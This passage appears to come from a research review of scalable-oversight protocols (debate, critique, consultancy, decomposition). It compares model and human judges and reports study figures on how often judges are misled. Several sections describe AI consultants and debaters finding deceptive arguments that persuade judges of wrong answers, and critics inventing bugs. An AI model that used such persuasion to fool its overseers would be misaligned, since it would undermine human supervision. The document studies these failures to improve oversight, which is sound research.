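Almost all the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs with gains, judges gave the same verdict after one critique as after the full debate on 94% to 99% of the items. For the larger Qwen pair, the scores and the average number of tokens per problem were as follows.

| What the judge read | Macro-F1 | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
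| Solution only | 0.661 | 21,100 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 38,000 |
| Solution and one critique | 0.846 | 30,600 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 60,300 |

One critique did better than consultancy and used fewer tokens, which is stronger evidence against the extra-computation explanation than the test with a second consultant. The same was true on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where a second consultant was not tested. With Gemini, the judge was wrong on 9.2% of the puzzles after one critique, which used 43,400 tokens per puzzle, and on 19.2% after consultancy, which used 59,100. With Opus, the error rates were 20.0% and 30.3%, and the critique again used fewer tokens.

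The critics failed to object to 22% to 53% of the wrong solutions, depending on the pair. They objected to correct solutions less often, in 0.8% to 1.7% of all puzzle debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of all programming debates. In one programming debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that reduced a counter and reported a wrong output. The proposer pointed out the omission, but the critic repeated the same trace.

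A reply can correct this kind of mistake, yet the later rounds added surprisingly little. False objections may have been too rare for replies to make much difference, and judges that check claims themselves may not need replies. Replies could also matter more in training, which this experiment did not include.

### What earlier critique studies counted

Many researchers expected critiques to help because of Saunders and colleagues' main experiment in 2022. They fine-tuned large language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries written by the model, by people doing an honest job, and by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Half of the labellers also saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could copy or edit them.

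With critiques, labellers found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without them. Their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Labellers found the deliberately hidden flaws 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The total time per summary stayed about the same.

The writers of the misleading summaries reviewed the criticism that labellers had submitted, to check whether labellers with help listed more flaws just because they accepted bad criticism. They considered 71% of the criticism valid when labellers had help and 73% when they did not, so the help did not make labellers noticeably less careful. But labellers with help submitted more criticism overall, so the number of invalid points also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Every summary in this check had a planted flaw, so the check can't show how often an invalid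 point would lead someone to reject a good summary.

Saunders and colleagues also tried using critiques to choose automatically between an honest and a misleading summary of the same text. A model wrote critiques of each summary and scored how helpful they were, and the summary with the less damaging criticism won. The method improved as the model wrote more critiques, but it never did as well as the same model's direct estimate of whether each summary had flaws. The model apparently detected problems that it could not put into a convincing critique. The researchers compare the procedure to a two-step debate. It is one of the few early tests in which critiques were used to reach a verdict.

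McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code, training CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques of programs by ChatGPT. So that they would know where the errors were, they paid contractors to add subtle bugs to the programs and describe them. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They rated whether each critique caught the known bug, whether it missed anything serious and whether it included trivial or invented problems.

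CriticGPT caught many more of the added bugs than the human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For errors ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more false ones, and the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training. People who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones wrote more complete reviews than people working alone and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone.

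Another experiment by McAleese and colleagues comes closer to measuring verdicts. They ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor reviewed answers rated flawless without critiques, this happened in 6% of cases. The comparison overstates the effect of reading a critique, because the answers reviewed with critiques were only those the critic had flagged. The experiment also had no answer key, so some of the lower ratings may have been mistakes.

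### What decomposition experiments measured

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a program cut a book into sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Labellers wrote and compared summaries for individual steps, and the researchers trained the model on their feedback. A labeller had to check a summary only against the section or summaries it was based on, so nobody had to read the whole book. Collecting the same kind of data on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

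For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but its average rating was well below the human average. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries from individual steps, because errors in the early summaries carried over into the later ones built from them.

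Some errors arose because a section was misleading on its own. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance. Given only this passage, the model wrote that someone had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller who sees the same passage might well approve the summary. Important themes can also build up from small details that no section summary would mention.

The study shows that decomposition makes feedback on long texts practical. It does not show how accurate that feedback was, and no group of labellers rated whole-book summaries with the help of critiques or a debate.

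Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, tested whether decomposition helps people repair programs. The researchers first recorded how quickly people repaired programs that had been divided in different ways, and gave a model examples of good and bad divisions. The model then rewrote 30 GPT-4 programs, each of which had failed at least one test. It split each program into smaller functions and described the purpose of each function, without changing the program's output on the tests. (A different Wen wrote the recursive-critique study.)

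The participants were 19 ordinary programmers and 11 experts, some of them medallists in programming olympiads. The ordinary programmers fully repaired 30.0% of the original programs and 63.3% of the divided ones, while the experts repaired 56.7% and 90.0%. With divided programs, the ordinary programmers took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get their programs to pass 68% of the test cases. Dividing the programs hardly helped on easy problems.

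Some ways of dividing a program were more useful for repairing it than others. When people compared two divisions without trying the repair, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, about chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing examples. If decomposition does poorly in a future experiment, the cause could therefore be a bad division rather than the method itself.

All 30 programs were wrong, so the participants never had to decide whether to accept one. Wen and colleagues did ask models to make that decision. On APPS, another set of programming problems, GPT-4's accuracy at judging its own programs rose from 10.2% to 42.9% with decomposition, and GPT-3.5's from 6.1% to 22.4%. These figures are suspiciously low for a yes-or-no question. They match whole numbers out of the 98 programs that failed the tests, so they probably show the share of wrong programs the models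 caught. If so, they don't measure how many correct programs the models rejected.

That missing number matters because decomposition gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a correct program has 20 parts, the judge assesses each part correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent. If the judge accepts a program only when every part passes, it will accept this one about 67% of the time.

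A brief search of the research literature found no experiment that compares decomposition with debate or critiques on the same items.

### A direct test of four kinds of help

Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run on programming problems. The expert model writes one solution per problem, and hidden tests determine which solutions are correct. The experimenter keeps 400 correct and 400 wrong solutions and doesn't tell the judge the proportion. If the expert is right 74% of the time, it takes about 1,500 problems to collect 400 wrong solutions. If two protocols lead to different verdicts on a fifth of the wrong solutions, the difference between the shares of wrong solutions the judge accepts will have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points.

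The same judge assesses every solution under every protocol, with no memory of its earlier verdicts. The same expert model provides all the help, in at most 600 words.

| Kind of help | What the expert model writes |
|---|---|
| Open consultancy | A defence of the solution |
| Critique | Objections to the solution, or a statement that it found none, with reasons |
| Debate | A critic's opening and reply, and the proposer's two speeches, at 150 words each |
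| Decomposition | A list of the program's parts, what each has to do, and a question for the judge about each |

A program should enforce the word limit. In preliminary training runs for their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic with no limit soon won by writing long critiques, which the judge preferred. The judge also needs the same reasoning budget under each protocol, or the extra questions will give decomposition an advantage.

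The decomposition should refer to parts of the original code without changing it. Rewriting the code, as Wen and colleagues did, would give the judge a different and perhaps more readable solution. The expert model should also write questions about the parts without indicating whether they are correct, since otherwise the decomposition would include a critique.

Two controls take little extra work. The judge should assess each solution without help, and the experimenter should score the critic's own opinion as if it were the verdict. If no kind of help lets the judge outperform both controls, there is little reason to use the judge with that critic, at least when the critic is honest.

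Critique is the better protocol if it is about as accurate as debate, because it needs less computation. Elasky and colleagues' results make this the most likely outcome for models without special training. Debate is most likely to help on correct solutions that the critic has wrongly attacked, because those are the only cases where the proposer has a false claim to refute. The experimenter should therefore report results on these solutions separately. If debate doesn't help even on them, the proposer's replies are probably not worth the extra computation.

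Decomposition would help most with incorrect programs that the critic approved, because a critique directs the judge to the flaws the critic noticed, while a list of parts makes the judge look at every part. Decomposition would be the better choice if it caught many of these programs without making the judge reject many more correct ones.

Consultancy made the judge too trusting on the puzzles, a problem it would have to avoid. With consultancy, Gemini's judge wrongly rejected 0.8% of all solutions, down from 10.8% when it saw the solution alone, but wrongly accepted 18.3%, up from 13.3%.

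Even if decomposition wins on programs, it might not win on other tasks, because code already consists of parts with fairly clear purposes. The experimenter should repeat the test on long stories, using pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries like those Saunders and colleagues collected. Some planted errors should be detectable from a single passage, and others only by connecting distant parts of the story. Decomposition will probably do well on the first kind but may fail on the second, where a critic who has read the whole story can point out the connection.

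## Choosing the judges: people, models and what they already believe

Many of the experiments described so far used language models as judges, even when the researchers wanted to know how well people could supervise AI. But a ranking of protocols found with one model as the judge may not hold for human judges, or even for another model.

### Why models stand in for people

Researchers use models as judges mainly because finding suitable people and collecting their verdicts takes so much time and effort. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people to find 68 suitable judges, and each session took about 11 minutes. For their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models. At 11 minutes each, 75,000 human verdicts would take almost 14,000 hours.

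Small models can do some of this work with very little computation. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with at most 14 billion parameters. The best of them, Phi-4, correctly judged whether an answer was right 89.6% of the time, giving only a one-word verdict. But these judges were given the reference answer, which made the task much easier than overseeing a stronger model.

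A model also keeps no memory between calls, so unlike a person it can judge the same question under every protocol. This advantage lasts only while the model stays the same. Companies can change a hosted model without notice, as Laddha and colleagues point out, so researchers should record the exact version or use a model they can download.

### Agreement with people is not enough

Researchers usually justify a model judge by showing that it agrees with people. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong models matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) sets a stricter standard, based on how well people agree with one another after allowing for chance. By this measure, 27 of 54 models reached the top tier.

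A model judge can agree closely with people and still rank two protocols differently. If a model and a person give the same verdict on 90% of two-answer questions, their accuracy can differ by up to 10 percentage points under each protocol. Their measured gap between the two protocols can therefore differ by up to 20 points, which is more than most of the effects in this field. The model has to show the same difference between protocols as people do, and researchers can only check this by testing both kinds of judge under both protocols.

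How well a judge performs also depends on the type of verdict it gives. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models agreed with people about the quality of debate speeches as closely as people agreed with one another, but strong models gave lower scores overall. A constant difference like this doesn't affect which speech ranks first, but it would affect decisions that depend on a pass mark. Phi-4, the best of Laddha and colleagues' judges on right-or-wrong verdicts, ranked only ninth at rating conversations.

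### Testing people on unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues compared people and models on the same 100 pairs of statements. They wrote ten pairs about each of ten technologies that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and lab-grown embryo models. One statement in each pair is true, and the false one fits a mistaken general belief. For example, someone who thinks that nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, when in fact it banned them.

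Participants first chose between two general statements about the technology. They then chose between two specific ones and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next, they either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a consultant with an assigned side. Finally, they chose between the two specific statements again. Each person took part only once.

| | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
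|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), and the small decline after consultancy is not. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. But a difference in significance does not show that the two protocols differ. That requires a direct comparison, which the researchers do not report for their human judges.

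The debate group started ten points lower, so the result depends on how the comparison handles this difference. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate, but this is not significant (p ≈ 0.24), and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +24 points. Comparing changes in accuracy gives debate an advantage of 18.8 points (p ≈ 0.03, without correction for multiple tests). This is probably an overestimate, because a group that starts low by chance tends to do better the second time anyway. A regression that adjusts for each person's first answer gives an advantage of about 12 points (p ≈ 0.09).

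More people in the consultancy group also started with the true general belief (60%, compared with 51% in the debate group). Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, which may have affected how hard people tried. The results favour debate but do not establish that it beats consultancy. Reliably detecting a true difference of 9 points would require almost 500 people per protocol.

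Debate raised accuracy most among people who started with a false general belief, from 20% to 44%, compared with 62% to 70% among those who started with a true one. Neither change is significant on its own after correction, and the first group still did worse than chance after reading a debate.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different one. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question under debate. That rate is not significantly better than guessing, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points. The benefit may carry over, but the experiment was too small to show it.

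### The same debates with model judges

Models already knew many of the answers, so Carro and colleagues tested them with and without an instruction to hold a true or false general belief. The table shows the accuracy of five judges before and after debate.

| Judge | No belief given | True belief given | False belief given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% to 90.4% | 86.4% to 99.5% | 16.7% to 5.6% |
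| GPT-4o | 86.4% to 84.9% | 89.9% to 95.0% | 17.7% to 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% to 91.3% | 97.0% to 100% | 3.5% to 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% to 78.9% | 91.4% to 93.4% | 13.1% to 8.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% to 47.5% | 77.0% to 62.0% | 11.3% to 17.5% |

Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = 0.044) and Gemma-3-4B became much worse (p < 0.01). Claude Sonnet 4 also declined, but not quite significantly (p = 0.068). Much of Gemma's failure came from the order of the arguments. After a debate, it was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Presenting both orders keeps the overall comparison fair but can't make such a judge useful.

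In some models, a protocol raised or lowered accuracy depending on whether the assigned belief was true. Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate when its belief was true and less accurate when it was false, so its average accuracy hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern, although neither change was significant. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with a false one. Claude apparently tended to side with the consultant, who was wrong half the time.

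A model told to hold a false belief is a poor stand-in for a person who actually holds one. The prompt told the model to respond authentically from the assigned belief, but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how models balance these instructions. People who really held false beliefs gained 24 points from debate, while the results for models told to hold one ranged from a 31-point loss for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model not shown in the table, to a 17-point gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

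These results also give little evidence on whether models and people rank the protocols the same way, because Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that judged both debates and consultancies. Without an assigned belief, it was right 78.9% of the time after debate and 76.6% after consultancy, which was not a significant difference. For the other models, the study shows only whether debate improved on their first answers. Improving was harder for judges that started near 90% than for people who started at 41%.

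### Contested claims about COVID-19

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which most people have weak opinions. Rahman and colleagues did the opposite and used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half of their 68 participants held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, again with assigned sides. Each protocol had 448 sessions, and participants answered before and after each one.

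| Judges | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Final accuracy was 10 points higher with debate, a difference Rahman and colleagues report as significant (p < 0.01). This is close to the 8.9 points in Carro and colleagues' study but is based on about five times as many verdicts per protocol. Each person judged several sessions, so the sessions are not fully independent. Together, the two studies suggest that debate modestly improves human judges' accuracy, though only compared with assigned consultancy, a weak baseline.

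Debate raised accuracy by seven points both among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. Its final lead over consultancy was 15.2 points in the mainstream group and 4.7 points in the sceptical group, where it was not significant (p = 0.2). The leads differ because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptical group more accurate, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

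The two studies also measured different kinds of prior belief. Rahman and colleagues' two groups started with almost the same accuracy, so people's general views on the pandemic hardly predicted which claims they would get right. In Carro and colleagues' debate group, people with a true general belief started at 62% accuracy and those with a false one at 20%, because the researchers wrote the items so that the false belief would lead to the wrong answer.

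Rahman and colleagues then gave the same claims to models. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, almost exactly as often as people, but it agreed with the human judge only 67.9% of the time. Two judges with these accuracies would agree about 58% of the time if their errors were independent. In consultancy, GPT-4o and the human judge agreed 52.2% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details and views on COVID-19. With debate, its accuracy rose to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with the participants stayed about the same, at 66.1%. With consultancy, its agreement rose to 64.7%. The researchers see the higher accuracy as promising for supervision. But a model that stands in for people in an experiment should make the same mistakes they do, so the added details made GPT-4o a better substitute in consultancy but not in debate. All the model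 judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, as people did, even though many of their individual verdicts differed from people's.

### What recording beliefs adds

Comparing a protocol with a separate direct-answering group shows whether the protocol helped overall, but not whose answers it changed. When Carro and colleagues tested consultancy, 34 of the 80 people changed their answer, almost equally often in each direction. With separate groups, they might have found accuracy of about 51% in one and 49% in the other, and concluded that the consultant had little influence. With debate, only 23 of 92 people changed their answer, and 19 of those changes were corrections.

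Judges' prior answers also show how a protocol fails. In Rahman and colleagues' study, consultants who argued for the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled 51% of the judges who had started out right. Average accuracy alone would barely distinguish a protocol that corrects many errors but creates almost as many from one that changes nobody's mind.

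Asking people for an early answer has two drawbacks. They may defend that answer because they have already committed to it, or change it on a second look without any help from the expert model. The experimenter can measure the first effect by asking only a random half of the participants for an early answer and comparing the two halves' final verdicts. A comparison group that answers twice with no help in between would measure the second.

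With models, the experimenter can avoid both problems by collecting the first answer in a separate call and leaving it out of the later prompt. In their debate prompt, Carro and colleagues repeated the model's first answer and told the model to take it into account. Their consultancy prompt referred only to the assigned belief. This difference may have made judges less likely to change their answers in debates than in consultancies. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because judges on the model panels, whose prompts did not repeat the first answer, also tended to move towards their assigned beliefs after a debate.

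### Replacing only the judge

A score can change when the judge is replaced, even if nothing else changes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this by giving the same responses to different model judges. The judges were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. On three of the four datasets, the judges chose the better of two responses.

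Newer or larger judges were often no more accurate. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a significant improvement after correction, both from the smallest Qwen model to the next. On LLMBar, a dataset designed to mislead judges, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. On another dataset, PandaLM, the largest Qwen model scored slightly lower than the smallest. The best judge was different on each of the three datasets.

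Better judges had less position bias, but it did not disappear. On LLMBar, swapping the order of the two responses changed 32.0% of the smallest model's verdicts and 14.7% of the newest MiniMax model's.

Asking the same model several times does little to solve these problems, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues estimated that errors in repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports an extreme case. On 84 items that a judging model called Jev Choice had confidently got wrong, three other language models gave the same answer as it did in at least 96% of their verdicts. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the official labels, but a majority vote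 would not correct the rest.

People's mistakes may be more varied than models'. Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts into 72 groups of three, each group on a single debate, and the majority was right 62.5% of the time. Individuals in the same experiments were right about 59% of the time after debate, and a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time. With only 72 groups, this is weak evidence of independence. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 judges showed no significant gain from debate, even with seven members.

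Yang and colleagues also had pairs of models debate their verdicts, which raised accuracy by up to 31.7 points. However, their program counted any initial verdict it couldn't read as a vote for the first response, and it didn't record how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore have come from replacing unreadable verdicts with readable ones.

Their audit shows that results from two judges are not interchangeable, even if one is a newer version of the other. It did not compare oversight protocols, so it can't show how often a new judge would reverse a ranking.

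### A procedure for choosing judges

1. **Choose at least three model judges from different developers.** Test them on the type of verdict the experiment needs, with the answers in both orders, and drop any judge whose verdict mostly depends on the order. Report each remaining judge separately, because a combined vote can hide a disagreement about which protocol is better.
2. **Record an answer and a confidence rating before the protocol begins.** For each protocol, report how many judges changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Either show model judges their earlier answer under every protocol or never show it.
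3. **Recruit people for all protocols at the same time and for the same pay.** Sort them by their first answer, then assign them to protocols at random within each group. This prevents a ten-point difference at the start like the one in Carro and colleagues' study.
4. **Give people and models the same finished transcripts.** If each judge questions the consultant, the judges no longer see the same evidence, so interactive versions need a separate test.
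5. **Compare the gap between protocols for people with the gap for each model.** With one verdict per person, reliably detecting a 10-point gap takes about 370 people per protocol. A sample of 100 per protocol has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is only enough to rule out a large reversal.
6. **Save every raw answer, the model's exact version and any verdict the program could not read.** If a judge has to be replaced, run the old and new judges on the same transcripts before combining their results.

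If the protocols rank differently with human judges than with model judges, the choice of protocol should depend on who will give the verdicts in practice. A company that uses a model to reward another model in training needs the ranking from tests with that model as the judge, and a team of human reviewers needs the ranking from tests with human judges.

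## Varying the strength of judges and debaters

Researchers want oversight protocols for models stronger than any they can test today. An experiment with one expert model and one judge gives a single score, which can't show whether better models would raise or lower it. The trend can therefore matter more than the score. If one protocol gives 80% accuracy but its accuracy falls as the expert improves, and another gives 70% but its accuracy rises, the second is more promising for future models. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says the field needs studies in which accuracy rises as debaters get better at winning.

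When people are the judges, the gap between experts and judge widens as the experts improve, because people's ability stays about the same. An experimenter can also widen the gap by keeping the same experts and using a weaker judge, which is easier because weaker models are always available. Carro and colleagues, who varied only the judge, consider the gap smallest for the commercial models and largest for the small open models and for people. Yet debate made people more accurate and made Gemma-3-4B, the smallest judge, much less accurate. A small model may do badly because it can't follow any argument, which is a different problem from facing a very capable debater. Weakening the judge is therefore a poor substitute for strengthening the experts, and a good experiment does both.

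### Rating persuasiveness with Elo

To plot accuracy against strength, researchers need a scale for strength. Khan and colleagues used the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Debaters argue against one another, and a debater's rating rises when the judge picks its side. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win this share of their debates:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

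$$\text{100 points ahead: } \frac{1}{1+10^{-0.25}} \approx 64\%$$

$$\text{400 points ahead: } \frac{1}{1+10^{-1}} \approx 91\%$$

Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Khan and colleagues gave a rating of zero to Claude 2.1 without any extra drafts. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping sides the second time.

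The calculation uses the judge's verdicts and no answer key. Researchers could therefore keep rating debaters on questions whose answers nobody knows. The drawback is that a high rating shows only that a debater wins, not that the truth does. With an answer key, researchers can go further and treat each debater as two players, one that always defends the correct answer (rating $E^C$) and one that always defends the incorrect answer ($E^I$). When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the formula predicts a judge accuracy of

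$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E^C - E^I)/400}}.$$

More persuasive debaters help the judge only when the difference between their ratings with correct and incorrect answers grows. Suppose a debater has a rating of 60 when defending correct answers and −60 when defending incorrect ones. The judge should be right in about 67% of its debates. If a better version of the debater gains 100 points on both sides, the ratings become 160 and 40, and the judge is still right about 67% of the time. If the debater improves only at defending incorrect answers, the judge's accuracy falls.

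### Stronger debaters and stronger consultants on hidden stories

Khan and colleagues tested whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. They built 20 debaters from four language models. Some debaters wrote several drafts of each argument and submitted the one most likely to persuade the judge, and others revised a draft after criticism. To rate persuasiveness, each debater met four opponents on 291 QuALITY questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on separate questions to measure accuracy, so that the two measures didn't share questions.

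Debaters had higher ratings when arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. Judges were also more accurate with debaters that had higher overall ratings. The underlying language model mattered most, and choosing among drafts helped more than revising.

The human judges' mistakes in the study suggest why stronger debaters would help. In 67% of wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had used evidence badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. A stronger debater is more likely to find the decisive line in the story.

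One weakness of the experiment is that GPT-4-Turbo both selected the drafts and judged the debates. When another model, GPT-4-Base, selected the drafts, judge accuracy was lower and less clearly linked to debater strength. However, accuracy also rose with debater strength when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates, so the trend was not just due to arguments tailored to one judge. Arnesen and colleagues add that the trend is ambiguous among the strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4, which matter most for a forecast.

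By contrast, accuracy fell as consultants got better at persuading the judge, because choosing among drafts helped them argue for wrong answers more than for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers, and that extra drafts gave them a chance to find deceptive arguments for wrong ones.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. The limit of 60% for a judge who agrees with 90% of assigned consultants is one case of a general rule. If the judge sides with the consultant in a share $w$ of sessions, and $w$ is above 50%, its accuracy cannot exceed

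$$150\% - w.$$

Khan and colleagues added the end point of this rule, 50% accuracy for a judge who always agrees, to the data before fitting their line. Debate has no such ceiling, because one side wins every debate.

The ceiling is a weakness of one-sided advice, but it also means that with a trusting judge, the accuracy curve can fall even if the consultants become no more deceptive. Arnesen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained their judge to be more sceptical, and it sided with the consultant 36% of the time before the consultant was trained in persuasion and 50% afterwards. The ceiling hardly applies in that range, and accuracy showed no clear trend.

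Khan and colleagues also tested different judge models on the same transcripts. Stronger judge models were more accurate with debate but hardly more accurate with consultancy, so debate's lead was smaller with weaker judges. A comparison that uses only a strong judge may overstate how much debate would help a weak one.

Human judges' accuracy also depended on debater strength, but not in proportion to the debaters' Elo ratings. Khan and colleagues collected 519 human verdicts on debates and consultancies by two weaker models, which model judges had rated at 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the debater in the main experiment. People were less accurate with both weaker models than with the strong debater. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker models, although these were 139 points apart and the better one was only 62 points below the strong debater. People and models evidently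 find different arguments persuasive, so an Elo rating applies only to the judge that produced it.

### A weaker trend when the judge sees everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues repeated the analysis on their wider set of tasks. They used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four drafts. The debaters made only opening arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings, drawn equally from the datasets. The researchers calculated separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers.

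Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer. On hidden-text tasks, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but the improvement was smaller and less consistent than in Khan and colleagues' study. On full-view tasks, this improvement almost disappeared. The debaters' ratings were closer together, judge accuracy varied little, and the correct side's advantage did not clearly grow with debater strength.

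Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge depends more on debaters when it can't see the text. If the honest debater fails to quote the key passage of a story, the judge has no other way to learn about it. On a full-view task, the judge can still read the problem and work it out if an argument is poor, so the quality of the argument matters less.

This is a plausible explanation, but the choice of judge also made a flat curve likely. Gemini Pro 1.5 was at least as capable as every debater it judged. It still needed the debaters when the text was hidden from it, but on full-view tasks GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B could offer little help with problems it could solve better alone. The researchers got broadly similar results with the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge, but even then only the two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5 were clearly stronger than the judge. The full-view results therefore show little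 about what happens when most debaters are stronger than the judge.

The full-view results of Elasky and colleagues show that the size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. The solve rates of expert and judge differed by 8.5 percentage points in the larger Qwen pair, which gained from debate, and by 8.7 and 13.2 points in the two pairs that did not. Only the critic's lead over the judge at assessing solutions matched the pattern of gains. This supports the idea that the benefit of debate depends on how much the judge relies on the critic, since a judge needs the critic only for errors it can't detect alone.

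Kenton and colleagues also noticed that both Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its general ability would suggest. They suspect that models prefer arguments from their own family. With only five debaters, one such bias can noticeably change the slope of a curve.

### Fitting a curve to general ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict the success of oversight at untested gaps in ability between an overseer and the model it oversees. They treated oversight as a game between the two and gave each language model a separate Elo rating for each role. In their debate game, one model judges while another argues both sides, and the judge wins by picking the correct answer. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

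Let $g$ be a model's general rating and $E(g)$ its rating in one role. Engels and colleagues assumed a curve that starts flat, rises in a straight line and ends flat:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & g \le g_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A model with general ability below $g_1$ can't play the game at all, and ability beyond $g_2$ doesn't improve its play, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Between these points, the slope $\alpha$ measures how much general ability helps in that role. With a slope of 0.5, a model with 100 more general points gains 50 points in the game. Because real data may cover only part of this curve, the researchers left out a flat section unless it improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. They first tried the method on a simple counting game,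 in which the models' ratings showed all three sections.

The debate experiment used 20 questions from each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, BoolQ, QuALITY and PrOntoQA. Each debate had three rounds. The 13 models had general ratings from 1103 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 1377 (a version of GPT-4o). The judge's curve sloped clearly upward, while the debaters' curve was almost flat. The pattern was similar on all four datasets, although 20 questions per dataset is a small sample for estimating these slopes.

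A summary post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes this as very promising and similar to Khan and colleagues' result, but it is a weaker result. The debater model argues both sides, so it wins the game whenever the judge is wrong. If stronger debaters made judges more accurate, as in Khan and colleagues' tournament, the debaters' curve would slope downwards. A flat curve means stronger debaters neither helped nor harmed the judge. The rising judge curve is good news if each new model judges its successor, but it doesn't help human judges, whose ability doesn't improve with each release.

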